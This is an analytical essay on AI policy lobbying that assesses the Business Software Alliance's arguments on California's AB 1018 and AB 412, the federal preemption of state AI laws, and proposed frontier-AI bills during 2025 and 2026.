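Albright's second objection was that AB 1018 was based on a misunderstanding of who does what in developing and using AI. In his example, one company makes a general-purpose model, a second sells a platform for building applications on it, and a third uses the platform to build a health care application. A fourth adapts that application to help hospitals decide which patients to treat first. The fifth, a hospital, may modify it again. Albright warned that the bill might treat all five as developers of high-risk AI.

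He was concerned that the bill covered systems "designed or used" for important decisions, so a customer could bring a supplier's product under the law by using it for one. The duty to test was narrower, requiring a developer to evaluate its system for each "developer-approved use", meaning a setting in which the developer intended the system to help make such decisions.

| Company | What it would know | What the 2025 bill would probably have required |
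| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model maker | Its training data and the model's general abilities | Some paperwork if it counted as a developer, but no testing for triage, which it did not intend |
| 2. Platform | How its tools work and perhaps who its customers are | The same, with a weaker case that it had produced a decision system at all |
| 3. Health care application | What the application is for and who buys it | Tests for any decisions about patients that it meant the application to support |
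| 4. Triage tool | That the tool will affect how soon patients get care | Full testing for accuracy and bias, and an audit from 2030 |
| 5. Hospital | Its patients, its staff's practices and the results | Notices, explanations and appeals, with exceptions for emergencies; a developer's duties if it substantially modified the tool and used it on more than 6,000 people in three years |

Albright wrote that the five companies "did not intentionally develop an AI tool for a high-risk purpose". That is wrong about the fourth company, which in his example adapted the software for triage. That company is also best placed to test the tool before hospitals buy it.

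He was right that the first two companies could not assess a hospital they did not know about, and the bill should have said that they didn't have to. The bill made this problem worse by requiring developers to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of changes their customers might make through fine-tuning. The 2026 text fixed most of these problems by excluding generative AI that was neither intended nor advertised for profiling people.

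#### Audits and enforcement

BSA supports impact assessments, but it wants companies to do their own. Albright objected that AI auditing had no common standards and might not be ready by 2030. He also said California would get ahead of international work on standards. In its letter on SB 53, BSA had also said that auditors might need access to trade secrets and personal data.

The Senate committee argued that audits stop companies from competing by skimping on safety and produce evidence for regulators and courts. It cited a 2024 report in which a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, called independent audits "central to any accountability structure". The agency also said that much work remained on standards, which partly supports Albright. But auditors are unlikely to invest in a service that few companies have to buy, and a deadline more than four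 years away would have given them a reason and the time to prepare.

Albright also asked how an auditor could judge what a developer's customers were doing. The auditor mostly wouldn't have had to, because its job was to check whether the developer had properly evaluated its system for the uses the developer approved.

His last objection was that too many officials could enforce the bill. The attorney general, local prosecutors, the state's Civil Rights Department and, in employment cases, the Labor Commissioner could have sued for up to $25,000 per violation. Albright also mentioned private lawsuits under existing laws. AB 1018 gave individuals no new right to sue, but it specified how compliance would affect cases under two state civil rights laws.

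Albright wanted the attorney general to have exclusive authority so that companies would not face conflicting interpretations. A single enforcer would be more consistent, and would probably also bring fewer cases, which suits the regulated companies. The Senate committee had justified audits partly by citing state agencies' limited resources and technical expertise. Albright's proposals would have removed the auditors and left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

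#### Withdrawal and defeat

Bauer-Kahan held the bill back on September 12, 2025, in the final hours of that year's session. CalMatters (2025) reported that this left time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. She called the pause "not a retreat" in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) said the industry's concerns had helped stop the bill.

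The bill returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form. It no longer required impact assessments or audits, and developers mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information. Most of the rights it gave individuals now applied only after an adverse decision. As in Colorado, the changes removed the testing that BSA said it wanted along with the provisions it disliked. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill. The bill never passed the Senate, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*.

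### AB 412

Bauer-Kahan's other bill, AB 412, would have required generative AI developers to document the copyrighted material they used in training and give copyright holders a way to find out whether their work was used, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026).

In August 2026, Albright argued in *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* that companies often could not answer copyright holders' requests under the bill. A copyright holder could identify a work by its registration number alone. The number leads to a record with details such as the title, author and date, but not to the work. To search its training data, a company needs the text, image or recording, so it would have to find a copy and compare it with whatever data it had kept, within 30 days. No public database links registration numbers to the works, and the US Copyright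 Office issued more than 441,000 registrations in 2023. Albright added that the bill set no limit on how many works one request could cover.

This is a real problem, though its severity depends on the work. A title and an author are enough to find a well-known novel but may be useless for finding an unpublished photograph. Lawmakers could have solved this problem by requiring copyright holders to send a copy of the work with each request. That would not have solved the other problem Albright raised, that the bill also covered models built years ago, whose developers may have deleted the records or never kept them.

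He was less convincing about who would have to comply. Albright warned that hospitals, banks and manufacturers that adapt other companies' models rarely see the original training data. But he acknowledged in the same article that the bill required them to disclose only the data they had used themselves. Some of his examples, such as fraud detection and predictive maintenance, often don't involve generative AI. He also suggested that artists who use AI tools could face lawsuits, but didn't explain how using a tool would make them developers.

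Supporters presented the bill as a modest request for information. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan said it did not restrict training, require payment or change copyright law. A supporter who went to Sacramento for the June 2026 hearings wrote in *standing strong* (2026) that copyright holders needed the information to make informed decisions about their work. These are good reasons to want the information, but they don't show how a company could find it from a registration number.

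The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee set it aside on August 3, the day before Albright's article appeared. CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026) shows that on August 13 the committee declined to send the bill to the full Senate, and it died when the session ended that month.

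## Federal law and the preemption of state AI laws

In November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Albright told the Associated Press that national AI laws would "be good for developing markets for the technology", according to Merica and Swenson (2024), in *SVP US Govt Relations Craig Albright Comments on National AI Laws*. In a statement issued by BSA (2025) the following June, he argued that a country's success in AI depends both on companies building the best models and on businesses throughout the economy adopting AI, and that national standards would give those businesses confidence.

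BSA's members have a financial interest in this argument because they make money when other businesses adopt AI. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Albright offered no evidence that companies were waiting for a federal law. In January 2026, with no such law in place, he described adoption as accelerating.

Albright's comments on the incoming administration were friendly. He said White House guidelines for the government's own use of AI could become the basis for a broader approach (Mitchell, 2024, *SVP US Govt Relations Craig Albright Comments on AI Coordination*). When Trump chose David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Albright praised Sacks's understanding of "the business and policy environment needed to unleash innovation" (Kelley, 2024, *BSA SVP US Government Relations Craig Albright Comments on Trump Pick*).

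In February 2025, Albright said the industry hoped the White House would resume its first-term work on research, technical standards and the workforce (Miller, 2025, *BSA SVP Government Relations Craig Albright Discusses Federal AI Policy*). Two days later, he welcomed remarks by Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run the White House science office, about the National Institute of Standards and Technology's role in writing AI guidelines (Miller, 2025, *BSA SVP Government Relations Craig Albright Comments on Kratsios' Understanding*). Neither statement dealt with state laws, which became the main dispute that spring.

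### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, before Congress had written any rules of its own, House Republicans included in their tax and spending bill a ten-year moratorium on state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems and automated decision systems. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 after exempting laws with criminal penalties from the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

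Senate rules keep most non-budget provisions out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the pause to federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to remain eligible for additional funds. The Center for American Progress argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan.

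Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted certain laws, then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributed its defeat to how Cruz had drafted it to satisfy the budget rules. Blackburn did not object to federal law displacing state law, but said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy.

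In BSA's *What to Watch on Tech in Congress' Tax Bill*, written in May 2025, Albright described the moratorium's purpose without endorsing it. He said it was meant to prevent "a potential worst-case scenario" in which conflicting state laws caused confusion and discouraged businesses from adopting AI. He also said the proposal had brought the idea of a pause further into public debate. In the same post he called the bill's tax treatment of research "a great step" and its money for government AI "a welcome step", but he did not praise the moratorium.

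In a statement on June 26, five days before the Senate vote, he went slightly further, saying that conflicting laws could become "a meaningful compliance burden" for companies that build or use AI. He still did not ask senators to support the moratorium. Richards (2025), who directs technology policy work at the US Chamber of Commerce, was more direct. He wrote that the existing patchwork of laws was already hurting small businesses and that a moratorium would give Congress time to develop a single framework.

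BSA was then working with state legislators on their bills, and supporting a ten-year ban would have made that harder. This may explain Albright's caution, though he has not given a reason.

### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order used agency action and conditions on federal funding to discourage these laws, as Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explained, but it could not repeal them. It led the Justice Department to join the lawsuit over Colorado's law, and it directed White House advisers to prepare federal legislation that would override state laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the final order limited this call for legislation in ways an earlier draft had not, after members of Congress from both parties objected to the draft.

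In a response that BSA (2025) published the same day, Albright welcomed the goal of a national approach and said he was pleased about the legislative proposal. He said "legislation grounded in areas of consensus" was the best way to remove barriers to AI. He did not mention suing states or withholding money from them, so BSA supported the least contentious part of the order without committing itself to the rest.

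### Preempt With Precision

Six weeks later, in BSA's *Preemption With Precision*, Albright proposed that when Congress creates a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach should override state laws on the same issue. BSA calls this principle Preempt With Precision.

Albright would preempt state laws only on issues where Congress can agree on a national rule, mainly because its members disagree about how far preemption should reach. The failure of the moratorium supports his reasoning. His approach also answers Blackburn's objection, at least partly, because no state law would be preempted until Congress had legislated on the same issue.

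He also argues that a patchwork of rules on one issue serves neither businesses nor consumers. He cites frontier models as an issue ready for Congress, but they were a weak example of a patchwork in January 2026. Only California and New York had passed broad safety laws for them, and New York was about to amend its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so the states were already reducing their differences themselves. The example has become stronger since then because Illinois now requires audits that California does not.

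National security is a more persuasive reason to start with frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address risks such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Albright says the federal government is often best placed to handle such risks. Federal agencies have access to intelligence and weapons expertise that state regulators lack. States would keep their role on issues such as consumer protection, fraud and working conditions.

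The principle limits which subjects a federal law can take away from the states, but sets no minimum level of protection for people. A federal law on frontier models could not displace Colorado's rules on automated decisions, but even a weak one could displace stronger state laws on frontier models. The Center for American Progress prefers a federal floor that states can exceed, as they can under the Clean Air Act. That would protect people in states that want stricter rules, but would give up the uniformity BSA is seeking.

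Albright suggests two designs for a frontier law. Congress could require developers whose models pose certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, much as California and New York do. Or it could set voluntary disclosure standards and exempt companies that meet them from state transparency rules.

Mandatory federal duties would bind every covered developer, while a voluntary standard would let each developer choose between the federal standard and the state rules, presumably whichever was easier. Most of the incentive to join would come from state law, since a company with no state obligations would gain little from an exemption from them. Albright does not say how demanding the voluntary standard should be or what would happen to a company that joined and then violated it.

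### Which laws address the same issue

Albright's proposal depends heavily on the word "issue", which he doesn't define. If Congress passed his mandatory design and required frontier developers only to publish safety frameworks, it would be unclear whether several kinds of state law were preempted.

| State law | Why it might survive | Why it might not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must report safety incidents to the state | The federal law would cover only frameworks and disclosures about them | Albright treats incident reporting as part of what SB 53 does about frontier safety |
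| AI companies may not punish whistleblowers | Albright would leave workplace protections to the states | A rule written only for frontier developers is arguably a frontier safety rule |
| Companies must pay for harm under ordinary negligence or product liability law | The law applies to all kinds of products and has nothing to do with disclosure | A developer might argue that it had met the national safety standard |
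| Frontier developers must pay for catastrophes their models help cause | Compensation is a different matter from disclosure | Both laws aim to prevent catastrophes |

Incident reports are the most troubling case. If "the issue" is frontier safety, a federal law that omitted incident reports could end the states' reporting duties without replacing them. If it is only the published framework, developers would still have to report the same incident to several states under different deadlines, the sort of duplication BSA wants to stop. Albright's outline of a federal law mentions frameworks and disclosure but not incident reports, so it does not settle which meaning applies.

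His voluntary design is clearer about liability. It would exempt companies only from "state transparency obligations", which should leave negligence and product liability claims unaffected.

In Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), whistleblower groups opposed any federal measure that would override state AI laws, because they did not want to rely on such distinctions. They said that people inside AI companies had been essential in exposing harms. Congress could remove much of the doubt by listing in the statute which state laws survive. Precise preemption would need that list, because a principle about "the same issue" leaves courts to decide how wide the issue is.

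### The coalition letter and the case for state laws

A week after Albright's post, more than 40 organizations made a broader request in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). They asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence" while it developed a lasting framework. BSA did not sign, but three other technology trade groups did: NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

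The coalition and Albright disagree about sequence as well as breadth. The coalition would suspend state laws first and write national rules later, whereas Albright would displace state laws only when Congress adopts a national approach. Anticipating the objection that a suspension would leave AI unregulated, the coalition said that existing laws and federal agencies would still govern it. It also argued that without a suspension, a few large states could set rules for the whole country, and that vague and inconsistent laws hurt startups most.

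Its weakness is that Congress may never take the second step, just as it never passed a federal privacy law. A suspension could also remove the pressure from states, which is one of Congress's reasons to act. It could then expire with nothing to replace it, or be renewed.

Supporters of state laws say states can test different rules before Congress adopts the ones that work. Thirty-six attorneys general argued that broad preemption would prevent states from responding quickly to new risks, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. The Center for American Progress argued that technology companies helped create the patchwork of state laws they complain about by often opposing federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. BSA, however, lobbied for a federal privacy law.

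The Center accepts that preemption can be appropriate when it is narrow and comes with strong federal protections. The preemption in Preempt With Precision is narrow, but whether it comes with strong federal protections depends on the bill.

### From opposing SB 53 to proposing a federal version

In August 2025, BSA opposed SB 53 as "extremely prescriptive". Five months later, Albright suggested mandatory federal duties that "generally" aligned with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

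This is partly because amendments in September had made SB 53 milder than the bill BSA opposed. But BSA had also criticized the bill for focusing on powerful models instead of high-risk uses, and the amendments kept that focus. Albright's federal proposal has the same focus.

BSA's choice had also changed. In August it could still hope that California would pass no frontier law. By January two large states had passed such laws, and a similar federal law would replace several sets of duties with one. A company can reasonably oppose a rule in one state and accept it nationwide, particularly when the subject is national security. But BSA had warned that this kind of rule could stifle frontier development, and a national version would apply to more developers. Albright does not address that warning in his post.

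### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative framework that the December order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce laws of "general applicability", such as laws against fraud.

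Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objected that neither phrase has an established meaning in preemption law. A state rule requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias enforces a general ban on discrimination, but its text is about AI, and the framework gives courts no way to decide which of the two matters. The article also noted that the framework would impose duties on AI developers only for child safety.

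The framework conflicts with Preempt With Precision because it would displace state laws on frontier safety without creating federal duties on the same issue. Espinel nevertheless welcomed it in a BSA statement, praising its attention to fraud, workforce training, developers' access to training data and the testing of AI systems. She repeated that BSA had urged Congress to pursue preemption "with Precision" and leave states appropriate flexibility, but did not say that the framework failed to do so.

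The Great American AI Act came much closer to BSA's idea. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4. It would require large frontier developers to plan for risks before releasing models and to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. In return, it would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft covered whistleblowers and independent verification of developers' safety work, which would have filled most of the gaps in Albright's outline.

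The preemption clause might still be broader than his principle allows. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the clause could displace several state laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* interpreted the draft as leaving states most of their authority over how businesses deploy AI. The division between development and deployment is hard to apply in practice. For instance, a state law requiring developers to check training data for bias could count as a rule on development, even though the federal duties concern catastrophic risk.

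Albright called the draft "credible and substantive" in a BSA statement (2026) and said it could be "a strong basis for further bipartisan work". He wanted to discuss its model definitions, thresholds, and auditing and reporting requirements. BSA had fought California's frontier bills on all of these subjects. He did not mention preemption, though he had proposed a principle for it in January.

### Frontier security and open-weight models

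BSA also addressed the release of AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In BSA's *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026), its global policy chief, Aaron Cooper, proposed a voluntary process that would give trusted defenders such models before the public, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In a BSA statement (2026) the next day, June 2, Espinel welcomed a White House order that adopted a voluntary, phased approach. BSA later proposed criteria for choosing the defenders, including a history of responsible conduct and an established role in cybersecurity. These criteria make sense for a dangerous tool but also favor established companies.

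In August, Espinel argued in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that restricting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, would raise costs and reduce competition. She asked governments to give companies guidance on checking where such models come from, to keep federal purchasing neutral, and to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that BSA appealed to lawmakers again on December 2, once more citing lower costs across industries. Software companies that build products on other companies' models benefit from having cheaper ones to choose from.

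Espinel's rule about conduct extends BSA's view that responsibility should follow control. Like BSA's case against SB 1047, it works badly when the user is an attacker. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control who gets them. Cooper's proposal is based on the idea that how a model is released matters a great deal. The two positions are compatible only if BSA accepts that the most dangerous models need a delay before anyone publishes their weights, an exception Espinel's article does not discuss.

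### The bills of late 2026

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier AI. Its sponsors wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Trahan had revised the bill, and it had two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before companies could release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

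All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A developer could therefore need federal approval for a model and still have to meet stricter state requirements. Under Preempt With Precision, the federal rules would replace the state ones.

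BSA appears to have made no public statement on any of the three proposals, two of which were only days old in early December. It also appears not to have commented on the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. One of Albright's earlier arguments against California's AB 1018 was that AI auditing might not be ready by 2030.
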